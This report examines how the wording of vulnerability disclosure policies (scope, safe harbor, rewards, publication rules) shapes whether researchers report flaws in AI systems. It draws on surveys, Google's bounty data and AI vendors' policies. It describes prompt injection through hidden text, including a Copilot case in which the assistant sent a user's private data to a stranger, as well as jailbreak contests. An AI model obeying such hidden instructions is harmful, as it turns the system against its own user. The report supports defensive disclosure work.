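# How the Wording of Disclosure Policies Affects Whether Researchers Report Flaws in AI Systems

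## What a disclosure policy contains and which decisions it can change

A disclosure policy is a published text in which a company explains how outsiders may test its systems, how they should report the flaws they find, and how the company will respond. Software makers were writing such policies years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Companies that train AI models or build tools on them have since adopted similar policies, often without adding anything about AI. The vendor is the company that makes or runs the system. A researcher is anyone outside the vendor who looks for flaws in good faith, paid or unpaid.

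The wording of a disclosure policy matters because nobody can order a researcher to test a product or report what she finds. The vendor can influence her only by changing what she expects to happen if she does either.

### From a discovery to a fix

Suppose a researcher uses an AI assistant that summarizes her email. She sends herself a message with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to end the summary with the word "pineapple", and the summary does. Her test is harmless, but a stranger could have sent her a message with a hidden instruction to forward her mail.

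The researcher now needs to know where to send her report. Some vendors publish this in a security.txt file, a short text file in a standard format at a standard place on a website. The file from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, links to a report form and the company's disclosure policy. Other vendors take reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that host reporting programs. The vendor or platform then triages the report, sorting it as valid, duplicate or out of scope. If it is valid, the vendor works out a fix and agrees with the researcher on when to make the flaw public. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises vendors to respond within a set time, such as two to three business days, to let the researcher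 check the fix, and to credit her publicly if she agrees. It is written for makers of software and online services in general. The same steps apply to AI products, except perhaps the fix. An engineer can usually correct an ordinary bug in the code, but a model's tendency to follow stray instructions may not sit in any one place that can be corrected.

What a researcher can expect when reporting a flaw depends on the vendor's disclosure arrangement. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, sorted the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% of the vendors had no reporting channel. They counted a document as a bare security contact if it contained an address and a few lines of text, as a vulnerability disclosure program if it set out scope and rules without offering money, and as a bug bounty program if it offered money.

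If a company publishes only a contact, a researcher knows where to write and little else. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a company email address works poorly for reporting anonymously or for working with the vendor while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. A vulnerability disclosure program also gives the researcher rules to rely on. A bug bounty program adds payment for reports and usually sets more conditions.

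Anthropic (2026) has run both an unpaid and a paid program. On May 7, 2026, it closed the unpaid program and directed researchers to the paid one. The paid program kept much of the earlier text, including most of the testing rules, the promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, and the promise not to sue. Both policies exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in separate contests, such as the one described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Outside those contests, the company offers researchers a bounty for some flaws and little more than a contact address for others.

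### What the vendor calls the thing she found

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property. For example, a site has a vulnerability if changing one digit in a web address brings up the titles of a stranger's chats. Engineers usually name three security properties: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the data) and availability (the service runs). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the same three to decide which vulnerabilities it will enter in the public catalogue.

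Flaws are the broader category, which includes unsafe, biased or false behavior that involves no security breach. For example, a model has a flaw if it gives the same school essay a lower mark when the student's name changes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

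A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a homework helper that should never give away answers might do so when a pupil asks for them as lines in a play. Prompt injection is text hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system follows as if it were an instruction, as in the pineapple email. In a jailbreak the user gets around the vendor's safeguards, whereas prompt injection lets someone else turn the system against its user. Prompt injection becomes more serious when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, such as an assistant that checks a calendar and books a meeting room.

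Which of these names a flaw is given can affect whether the researcher is paid. OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems that covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. A separate private program, described in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology (one that works across a set of forbidden questions). The pineapple email as it stands would earn nothing under the safety bounty, because OpenAI requires a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data. To qualify, the researcher would have to demonstrate one of these, and whether she may do so depends on another part of the policy.

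### The clauses and the four decisions

Piao and colleagues divide disclosure policies into 15 elements. Seven clauses account for most of a policy's effect on a researcher's decision. The table illustrates them with examples from the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published on May 7, 2026.

| Clause | What it settles | Anthropic's version | Decisions it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems and kinds of flaw the vendor accepts | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations | Whether to test, whether to report |
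| Permitted testing | What a researcher may do while looking | No attacks on other people's accounts; no exploitation beyond the minimum needed as proof | Whether to test |
| Safe harbor | When the vendor will refrain from legal action | No legal action over research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith | Whether to test, whether to report |
| Rewards | What the vendor pays, and for what | Payment for the first reproducible report only | Whether to test, whether to report, to whom |
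| Publication rules | When the researcher may tell others | Not before written confirmation from Anthropic | Whether to publish, whether to report |
| Reporting channel | Where the report goes and in what form | A form on HackerOne; an email address for jailbreaks | To whom |
| Response times | When the vendor will answer | Acknowledgement in three business days; no fixed date for a repair | Whether to report, whether to publish |

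Before a researcher has anything to report, she must decide whether to test the system. She wants to know what she may test and what happens if she oversteps. CISA and its partners urge vendors to set the widest scope they can, arguing that arbitrary limits do not hold back attackers and so should not hold back researchers. A vendor cannot easily tell when its policy has put someone off testing, because a researcher who reads the rules and leaves sends neither a report nor a complaint.

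Once a researcher has found a flaw, she must decide whether to report it. She cannot recover the time she spent testing, so the decision depends on how much work reporting will take, what response she is likely to get, and the risk of attaching her name to the testing.

It can be hard for a researcher to work out who should receive a report about an AI flaw. A flaw in a tool may come from a model that another company trained, and Piao and colleagues note that the researcher may not even know which model the tool uses. According to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, vendors often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Reporting takes more effort if the same trick works on several companies' models. Anthropic's old unpaid program, for example, asked researchers to send a separate report to each affected company.

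The last decision is whether to publish, and publication rules govern it most directly. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long mediated between researchers and vendors. Its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* puts the normal wait before publication at 45 to 90 days and treats any such figure as a starting point for negotiation. Publication rules also affect the earlier decision to report. CERT/CC's *Avoid Unnecessary Risk in Finding Vulnerabilities* warns vendors against demanding non-disclosure agreements, because many people who find vulnerabilities would rather not report them than sign one. CERT/CC's experience is mostly with ordinary software, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of product.

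### A simple model of the decision to report

A little arithmetic shows how the clauses trade off against one another. Write

V = pR + B − c − qL

where V is what reporting is worth to the researcher, p is the chance that the vendor accepts the report, R is the reward, and B is any other benefit, such as public credit. The cost of writing the report up is c. The last term is the risk: q is the chance, as she perceives it, that reporting brings legal action or a ban from the product, and L is what that would cost her. She reports if V is above zero.

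Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.3, R = $2,000, B = $100, c = $300, q = 0.01 and L = $20,000. The expected reward is $600 and the expected loss is $200, so V = $600 + $100 − $300 − $200 = $200. Because V is positive, she reports.

If the vendor describes its scope so vaguely that she halves her estimate of p, to 0.15, V becomes 300 + 100 − 300 − 200 = −$100. If the scope is clear but the vendor says nothing about legal action, and her q rises from 0.01 to 0.03, V becomes 600 + 100 − 300 − 600 = −$200. In both cases V is negative, so she doesn't report the flaw, even though the reward hasn't changed.

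In this example L is ten times R, so one extra percentage point of legal risk lowers V by as much as a ten-point drop in the chance of acceptance. At q = 0.03, a vendor that changed only the reward would have to raise it to about $2,700 to make reporting worthwhile for her again. In an unpaid program, R is zero, V is −$400 at the original risk, and the other benefits would have to be worth more than $500 for her to report.

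The formula also helps explain why a flaw that several models share may reach only one company. If three vendors have the flaw and only one pays, reporting it to the other two takes the researcher more time and earns her no reward. She can reuse some of her text, but the forms differ. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers tell only one developer, though they give no figure.

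Economists' models of bug bounties have much the same structure. In Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a researcher weighs the bounty and a gain in reputation, both multiplied by her chance of being first to find the bug, against the effort of searching. Oyama, Kamba and Ota's *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) adds a cost of taking part, which represents the working demonstrations, deposits and caps on submissions that platforms and vendors have introduced, largely in response to a flood of AI-generated reports. Researchers in this model join only if the expected payoff covers that cost, which attackers avoid because they file no reports. The race to be first also affects p, because a valid report earns nothing if someone else sent it earlier. Neither model has a counterpart to qL for honest researchers. Legal risk appears only as a deduction from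 the attacker's gains, which seems a serious gap if fear of legal action by vendors is as common as researchers' own accounts suggest.

The simple formula leaves out duty and curiosity. Someone who thinks users are in danger may report even when V = −$200, and someone who enjoys the puzzle may never have read the policy. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as equal to a certain loss of $200, though most people would much prefer the certain loss. It covers only the decision to report. To decide whether to test, a researcher would have to multiply V by the chance of finding anything and subtract the value of the hours spent searching. Finally, q should count only the legal risk that reporting adds, because some of the risk comes from the test itself, which the vendor may already have in its logs.

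The most important omission for AI is probably the option of publishing a flaw without reporting it. Comparing V with zero assumes that a researcher who doesn't report stays silent, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks go straight onto social media. If a post would bring her $300 worth of attention, she would choose it over a report worth $200.

### Text, belief and conduct

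The probabilities in the formula are the researcher's own estimates, so a vendor that rewrites its policy changes p or q only if she reads the new text and believes it. It therefore helps to distinguish the written policy, what researchers think it means, and what the vendor does when a report arrives. Counting clauses measures the text, surveys measure researchers' beliefs, and only records of reports, payments, fixes and threats show the vendor's conduct.

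A policy's text, what researchers know about it, and what the company does can all differ. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues talked to researchers who find AI flaws and learned that many did not know about existing reporting channels, OpenAI's and Anthropic's in particular, or could not tell which one applied. The quality of the wording made no difference to those researchers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet Piao and colleagues found that the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. A researcher who relied on the text alone would have set p too low.

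Sometimes the protection a policy offers depends on how the company applies it. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but keeps the "sole determination" of who has done so. Even a careful reader has to guess how the company will use that clause, and the best evidence is how it has treated other people.

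## What attracts researchers to a program: stated preferences and a change in rewards

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys and interviews about what researchers want from bug bounty programs and how they choose among them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the two largest platforms, hosted about 3,300 programs at the time. A later study examined what researchers did when Google increased its rewards, one of the things researchers in the first study said they wanted. Both studies concern ordinary software, and nearly everyone in them was already sending reports to paid programs.

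### What bounty hunters say they want

Between May and December 2019, 56 bug hunters completed an online survey of mostly open questions. Akgul and colleagues condensed the answers into 54 factors: 15 reasons for choosing a program, 16 challenges, 10 benefits and 13 useful platform features. In a second survey, 159 people rated all 54 on a seven-point scale. Most of them had probably answered one of the 586 direct messages the team sent to people who had written public bug reports. The team also interviewed 24 people, for 43 minutes on average, to learn the reasons behind the ratings.

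The obvious way to rank the factors would be to average the ratings. But an average treats the step from "moderately" to "very" important as equal to the step from "very" to "extremely" important, and there is no good reason to think it is. Akgul and colleagues therefore used only the order of the ratings, that is, which of two factors a participant rated higher. A statistical model (a version of the Bradley–Terry model) turns all these paired comparisons into one "worth" score for each factor, written π. The chance that a participant puts factor j above factor k is then

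π_j / (π_j + π_k)

As reasons for choosing a program, scope scored 0.156, reward 0.120 and permission to publish 0.027. Scope therefore has a 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.027) = 85% chance of ranking above permission to publish, but only a 57% chance of ranking above reward.

The scores within a group add up to one, so each depends on which other factors are in the group. The 0.120 for reward, as a reason for choosing a program, is therefore not comparable to the 0.120 for disappointing responses, as a challenge. The table gives the scores most directly relevant to policy wording, with the number of people in the first survey who named each factor without being prompted.

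| Group | Factor | Worth score | Listed it unprompted (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program | Scope | 0.156 | 28 |
| Choosing a program | Reward | 0.120 | 36 |
| Choosing a program | Bounty table (amounts for each type of bug) | 0.117 | 16 |
| Choosing a program | Legal safe harbor | 0.098 | 4 |
| Choosing a program | Permission to publish | 0.027 | 6 |
| Challenges | Poor responsiveness | 0.130 | 30 |
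| Challenges | Dissatisfaction with responses, such as a lower reward than expected | 0.120 | 26 |
| Challenges | Unclear scope | 0.082 | 3 |
| Challenges | Limits on publication | 0.041 | 2 |
| Challenges | Legal threats | 0.028 | 2 |

Scope came first largely because researchers use it to guess how much they will find. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope, reasoning that more systems contain more bugs. Some also said that attackers ignore scope limits, so a researcher confined to a narrow scope cannot test the product as an attacker would. Ten interviewees had been frustrated by scopes that were vague, out of date or otherwise imprecise. Two said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid arguing with the program's managers about whether it was in scope. Although only two people said this, it is direct testimony that a scope clause can stop a report after the researcher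 has done the work.

Rewards matter to researchers, but they read a bounty table in different ways. Three interviewees who specialize in severe bugs cared about the top amounts. Three others looked at the payments for minor and mid-level bugs because they didn't expect to find anything critical. Seven thought the table was a poor guide to their earnings, which depend more on how many bugs they can find. In the formula V = pR + B − c − qL, they were considering p as well as R. One of them preferred a program with modest payments that he knew well, because he could report more bugs to it.

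Money also scored only somewhat higher than learning and enjoyment as a benefit of bug hunting (0.191, against 0.170 and 0.140). Eight interviewees said something else mattered more to them than payment. One looked for programs that pay nothing, because bugs are easier to find there. Reputation, which is included under B in the formula, scored only 0.048 as a benefit, and gifts such as T-shirts scored 0.013.

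Permission to publish scored low among participants' reasons for choosing a program, but they rated the chance to read other people's published reports as the third most useful platform feature, at 0.137, and 18 interviewees said they learn from such reports. A vendor that forbids publication may therefore lose few bounty hunters, but if every vendor did so, new hunters would have much less to learn from.

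### The people missing from the survey

A safe harbor ranked fifth among 15 reasons for choosing a program, even though legal threats ranked fifteenth among 16 challenges. Most interviewees called programs without a safe harbor risky, so they presumably avoid those programs and face few legal threats.

Legal threats may also rank low because the survey missed people they had deterred. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part in bug bounties but could not, and that they saw no clear way to recruit them. If 200 people think about testing companies' products and 50 give up because they fear a lawsuit, a survey of the other 150 could easily put legal threats near the bottom of the list, even though those threats had removed a quarter of the potential researchers. This survivor bias doesn't affect all the challenges equally. Researchers learn how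 slowly a vendor replies only after sending a report, so most people with that complaint can still be surveyed, whereas fear of the law can deter people before their first test. The figure of 0.028 for legal threats, compared with 0.130 for poor responsiveness, therefore probably understates how much the law matters.

A survey of bounty platform members is also unlikely to include the views of researchers who refuse confidentiality clauses that limit publication, because those researchers have little reason to join.

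The bias probably runs the other way on money, since the team recruited from a community where programs pay for bugs. However, few of the participants lived on bounties. Of the 115 raters who gave their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than about $30,000, including 33 who earned less than $1,000. People may also describe their motives inaccurately, and a vendor cannot use a ranking to work out how many more bugs it would receive if it paid another $1,000.

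### Google's reward increase

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of a change in a published text. In July 2024, Google issued a new reward table for its main bounty program, after leaving the amounts more or less unchanged since 2013. The authors all have posts at Google Research and used the company's internal records, which outsiders cannot check.

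The top reward, for finding a way to run one's own commands on Google's servers through one of its most sensitive applications, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The reward for an attack that runs code in a logged-in victim's browser rose from at most $7,500 to $20,000. For the least important products, the reward for running commands on a server stayed between $1,337 and $5,000. The new reward table also had three rows instead of one for logic flaws that leak data or get around security controls, divided by how sensitive the exposed data is. Because researchers got both more money and a clearer idea of what Google wanted, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

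Wang and colleagues counted 957 distinct, valid vulnerabilities, which they call bugs, from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. They excluded invalid and duplicate reports, as well as bugs from special grants and invitation-only events. The figures therefore cover only useful findings, and the total number of reports could have changed quite differently.

The program received an average of 35.38 bugs a month before the change and 48.33 a month in the six months from July 2024, an increase of 12.94, or about 37%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but if the monthly count was already rising, the later average would have been higher even had researchers ignored the new table.

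A regression discontinuity design deals with this by fitting one line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between them at the point of the change. For all bugs, the estimated jump was 10.08 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.01 to 28.16. The p-value was 0.27, so a jump at least this large would occur about 27% of the time if the new rewards had no effect. That is far too often to conclude that the new table raised the total.

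The evidence is better for bugs in the top tier, the products where a flaw could do the most damage. The monthly average rose by 3.00, and the estimated jump was 2.34 (p = 0.028). But the counts are small. Based on the published proportions, roughly six such bugs were reported to Google in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. Wang and colleagues also tested two other kinds of valuable bug and found no significant jump in either, which makes the top-tier result somewhat less convincing. The test can also miss gradual increases, which better rewards would produce if serious bugs take months to find.

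### How many more bugs the money bought

Economists measure this kind of response with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs reported. Wang and colleagues used the average amounts Google paid, which are lower than the maximums in the table.

Reports that Google's reviewers marked as having high merit, meaning exceptional quality, rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month (211.11%), while the average payment rose from $5,063.82 to $13,016.69 (157.05%). The elasticity is 211.11 / 157.05 = 1.34. For bugs of high or critical severity, the same calculation gives 55.05 / 229.80 = 0.24. Severity describes how bad the attack is, while the tier describes the product it hits, so the two groups overlap but are not the same.

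The elasticity of 7.24 for the top tier is based on so few bugs that its confidence interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44. The elasticity of 1.34 also has a wide interval, from 0.36 to 5.39, so high-merit reports may have risen faster or slower than the payments for them. Google's staff judged the merit of the reports, and they knew that the rewards had changed.

The elasticity for all bugs together was about 0.21. The average payment rose from $1,507 to $4,175, and Google's monthly spending on these bugs rose from roughly $53,000 to $202,000, or about $11,500 for each additional bug. That figure is high partly because the raise also went to people who would have reported anyway, and it doesn't reflect the improvement in the mix of bugs. The top tier's share of all bugs rose from about 1% to about 7%, while the share from ordinary Google applications fell by half.

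About as many people sent their first report each month after the rewards changed in July 2024 as before. But a small group of the new arrivals found many more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and none of the highly productive ones had moved over from Google's other programs. Researchers who already knew the program also contributed more top-tier and high-merit bugs.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across a bug while using a product for another purpose. An incidental researcher has already found the bug, so the reward only has to make the report worth writing. Once pR comfortably exceeds c, the effort of writing the report, raising R further has little effect. A professional decides where to spend the next month, and a higher R at Google can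 outweigh what another company offers. If she switches, Google receives bug reports that would otherwise have gone to another vendor. The data cannot show how often that happened.

### Other things that could explain the rise

Google also had two programs whose reward tables stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. If something else had made everyone hunt harder for bugs in late 2024, the counts in these programs should have risen too. Their combined count went from 14.88 to 16.5 bugs a month, which is not a significant change. This supports the idea that the new rewards made a difference in the main program.

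This comparison is rather weak, however. The two programs cover different software from the main one and share few researchers with it. Their average payment per bug also rose by 76%, even though the published amounts had not changed. Google (2025) also reported that total payments in the abuse program grew by 40% in 2024. But the company also raised the amounts in several of its other programs that year, so researchers may have been responding to the general news that Google paid better.

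The main complication is that Google moved its cloud products into a separate program in October 2024. The new program offered similar rewards, and its announcement may itself have attracted attention. Bugs in cloud products had made up about 40% of the total. When Wang and colleagues excluded them from the whole period, the overall rise disappeared, but the rises in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. A large grant that drew leading researchers away from the main program in December 2024 may partly explain why the overall rise disappeared. The number of undiscovered bugs in Google's software may also have changed, and Wang and colleagues could not check every outside buyer, including brokers who buy ways of attacking software and often pay far more than vendors do.

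So the increase probably brought Google more of its most valuable bugs, but it is doubtful that it brought more bugs overall. It is unclear how long the gain lasted. Total counts kept growing through September 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to decline later that year. By then researchers had better AI tools, other companies had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to the abuse program, which made that program less useful for comparison.

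The study's timing matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because a higher reward mostly attracted people in 2024 and now also attracts automated reports that take almost no effort to produce. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google has temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program, one of the two in the comparison. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. GitHub responded to a similar flood by splitting its bounty into a public and a private program, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

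Google has also changed its rewards. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes lower standard rewards for the Chrome browser, where AI tools make it easy to write long reports of little value, and a much higher top reward for Android. Google now asks for short reports with a working demonstration. The new rewards fit the 2024 result, in which the extra money had the largest effect for the hardest bugs, though a researcher with a modest but real finding in Chrome may earn less than before.

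### What vendors pay for flaws in AI systems

Few vendors tell researchers in advance what they will pay for an AI flaw. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 33 ran a bounty program with public reward information that applied to AI flaws. Twenty of these paid for AI flaws on their ordinary scale. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other vulnerabilities of similar severity, often because they classed their AI products as core assets, but they paid no more than for the most serious ordinary vulnerability. Four paid less, perhaps because they thought AI flaws were less harmful or easier to find.

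Google's top reward is considerably smaller. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the rewards that the company introduced in October 2025. The highest, $20,000, is for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app. The same attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000, as does leaking sensitive data from either kind of product. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that stealing a model or making phishing easier earns up to $5,000, and that bonuses for an exceptional report can raise the maximum to $30,000. That is still less than a third of the $101,010 reward that Google introduced in 2024 for its worst conventional vulnerabilities.

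OpenAI's public program for safety flaws has a lower maximum reward. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a researcher can earn up to $7,500 for a severe and consistently reproducible problem, and must also propose clear steps to reduce it. OpenAI's separate program for security vulnerabilities pays up to $100,000, up from $20,000 in 2023. These figures come from GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program*, which conflates the two programs. OpenAI may move a report from one program to the other after it arrives, so a researcher whose finding could fit either program has trouble estimating R before she starts.

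Microsoft's rewards depend heavily on the product. For its consumer assistant Copilot, Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for inference manipulation, which means making a model respond in ways its maker did not intend. The top amount requires a flaw of critical severity and a high-quality report. A low-quality report of the same flaw earns $12,000. For inference manipulation in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software, Microsoft pays at most $8,000.

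Microsoft has also used rewards to encourage reports of less serious flaws. In February 2025 it began paying up to $5,000 for moderate vulnerabilities in Copilot and kept the maximum at $30,000, SecurityWeek reported. This is nearly the reverse of Google's change, which put most of the money into the top rewards. Microsoft's approach may suit incidental researchers better, since they are more likely to stumble on a moderate flaw than a critical one. However, the consumer Copilot table still lists $0 for moderate cases of inference manipulation, so the new payments do not cover every kind of AI flaw.

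Vendors offer large prizes for jailbreaks in separate contests that limit who may enter. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in an area such as chemical or biological weapons, and in 2025 it raised this to $25,000 for a test of updated safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions.

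A contest prize is hard to compare with an ordinary bounty. In the OpenAI contests, the full $25,000 goes only to the first success, and smaller awards for partial success are at OpenAI's discretion. A researcher must also apply to compete. If she puts her chance of winning at 2%, the full prize is worth $500 to her before she counts her time. She has to find the right kind of flaw, in the right model, while the contest is open, so a universal jailbreak found a month after the deadline would not earn the prize.

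### Who takes part, and what carries over to AI

The large programs are growing. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company's payments rose by more than 40% in 2025, to over $17 million, shared among more than 700 researchers. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* reports that Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers, up from $17 million to 344 a year earlier. The number of researchers Microsoft paid therefore rose by 63%, while its average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. These figures do little to explain the growth, because they cover all kinds of products and both companies changed several things at once.

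Microsoft widened the scope of its bounty program to include vulnerabilities in third-party components, among other things. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the company has since received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. This agrees with the high rank that Akgul and colleagues' participants gave to scope, but it is weaker evidence than the Google study because some of the researchers might have reported the flaws to Microsoft without a reward.

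For AI flaws alone, the amounts are much smaller. By October 2025 Google had paid a little over $430,000 for vulnerabilities in AI products. Yet researchers filed more than 70 reports on AI and earned over $400,000 at a single invitation-only event in Tokyo that April. If the larger figure includes the event, nearly all the money went to a small group of invited specialists, and the published reward table had brought in very little. If it doesn't, Google spent about as much on one event as on all its other rewards for AI flaws. Either way, personal invitations seem to have mattered a great deal, but neither of the two studies examined them, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left such events out.

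The Google result probably carries over best to flaws that resemble ordinary vulnerabilities, such as an agent that leaks a stranger's files. Professional bounty hunters already have most of the skills for that work and can compare the reward with what they would earn elsewhere. The result may not hold for people who study bias, deception or dangerous advice, because many of them draw a salary from a university or a nonprofit and need publications more than bounties. The survey by Akgul and colleagues is weak evidence about academics, since only 19 of the 159 people who rated factors had a professional, master's or doctoral degree.

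Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctoral student thinks a paper about a flaw is worth $3,000 to her career. A vendor offers $7,500 for the report, but she puts her chance of acceptance at 20%, and the rules let the vendor delay the paper until it no longer matters. Her expected reward is $1,500, half the value of the paper she would give up. Permission to publish matters more to her than the bounty, although permission scored only 0.027 among bounty hunters. The vendor could win her over by doubling the reward, but setting a firm publication date might also work and cost much less.

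Other AI researchers are incidental in Wang and colleagues' sense. A teacher who notices that a homework helper gives lower marks to students with certain names was not looking for a bounty and may not know that one exists. A shorter form might encourage her to report the flaw more than a larger reward would. Raising the reward R does not encourage reports of flaws that the policy excludes, because p is zero for those flaws and pR stays zero.

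## Which AI flaws a policy accepts, and which it calls expected behavior

Whether a vendor accepts a report on an AI flaw depends first on whether its policy covers that kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues made the broadest count of what policies cover. Their figures come from the policy texts, so they show what a researcher would find if she looked up a flaw before reporting it. Piao and colleagues did not study how many researchers check the policy first, or what those researchers do next.

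### What 264 vendors put in writing

The team started from lists of AI products in nine categories kept by Gartner, a technology research company. They grouped the products by company, which gave 264 vendors, from makers of large models to sellers of code assistants and data science tools. They excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, the team searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web for a policy, then checked the company's own site. They found policies for 168 vendors and none for the other 96.

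Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The team drew 422 passages from their policies, and two of the authors independently labeled a random 100 of these by theme. Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what luck would produce, came to 0.816:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.816 means that the two labelers agreed on about 89% of the passages, if they would have agreed on 40% by chance. Another team would probably label most of the passages the same way. The first author then labeled the remaining passages alone.

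The policies named particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times, 94 times to accept them and 46 to exclude them. The table gives the counts for ten kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting at data one should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Acting without authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
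| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Information disclosure through unexpected behavior | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage from a model | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements given as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages come from these counts, and two percentages differ slightly from the figures in the paper's text. Each percentage covers only the very few vendors that name the flaw. Of the 264 vendors, 253 had no public position on jailbreaks, so if one vendor moved jailbreaks from its excluded list to its accepted list, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 36%.

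The team also searched archived web pages and the change logs of bounty platforms, and found 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. Tripadvisor made the earliest change in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty program. Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection in 2020. Seven companies changed their policies in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Changes to what vendors accept made up 38% of the total, twice the share of changes to what they exclude.

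Some of these changes came long after the relevant research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample expressly accepted reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which spread widely on social media within months of ChatGPT's release.

Policies also cover little of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues matched 320 entries in a public database of AI incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Few vendors would therefore accept a report that a chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names. The database draws heavily on news stories, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy failures and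 misses leaks that vendors fixed quietly.

### Naming the attack or naming the harm

In tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant read a document containing hidden text and sent the recipient's private data to the stranger who had sent the document. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June, according to Willison (2025), a programmer's blog that has followed prompt injection closely.

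A researcher could look for this flaw in a policy by its method, "prompt injection", or by its effect, "access to other people's data". In the counts above, ten of the 14 policies that name the method accept it, as do all nine that name the effect. The vendors in the two groups only partly overlap, so the difference doesn't prove that any one company would treat the same report in two ways. But if a policy excludes prompt injection and accepts data theft, its rules contradict each other for this flaw, and the researcher cannot know which one the person who triages her report will apply.

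Describing a flaw by the harm it causes does not always get it accepted. For example, fewer than half of the policies that mention "harmful output" accept reports of it. Vendors reliably accept the kinds of security breach they recognized before they had AI products. Piao and colleagues argue that if private data leaks, the vendor should pay for the report whether the attacker used a prompt injection or a conventional attack on the database. Vendors accept leaks less often when the policy describes them as something a model does, with acceptance rates of 67% and 78%.

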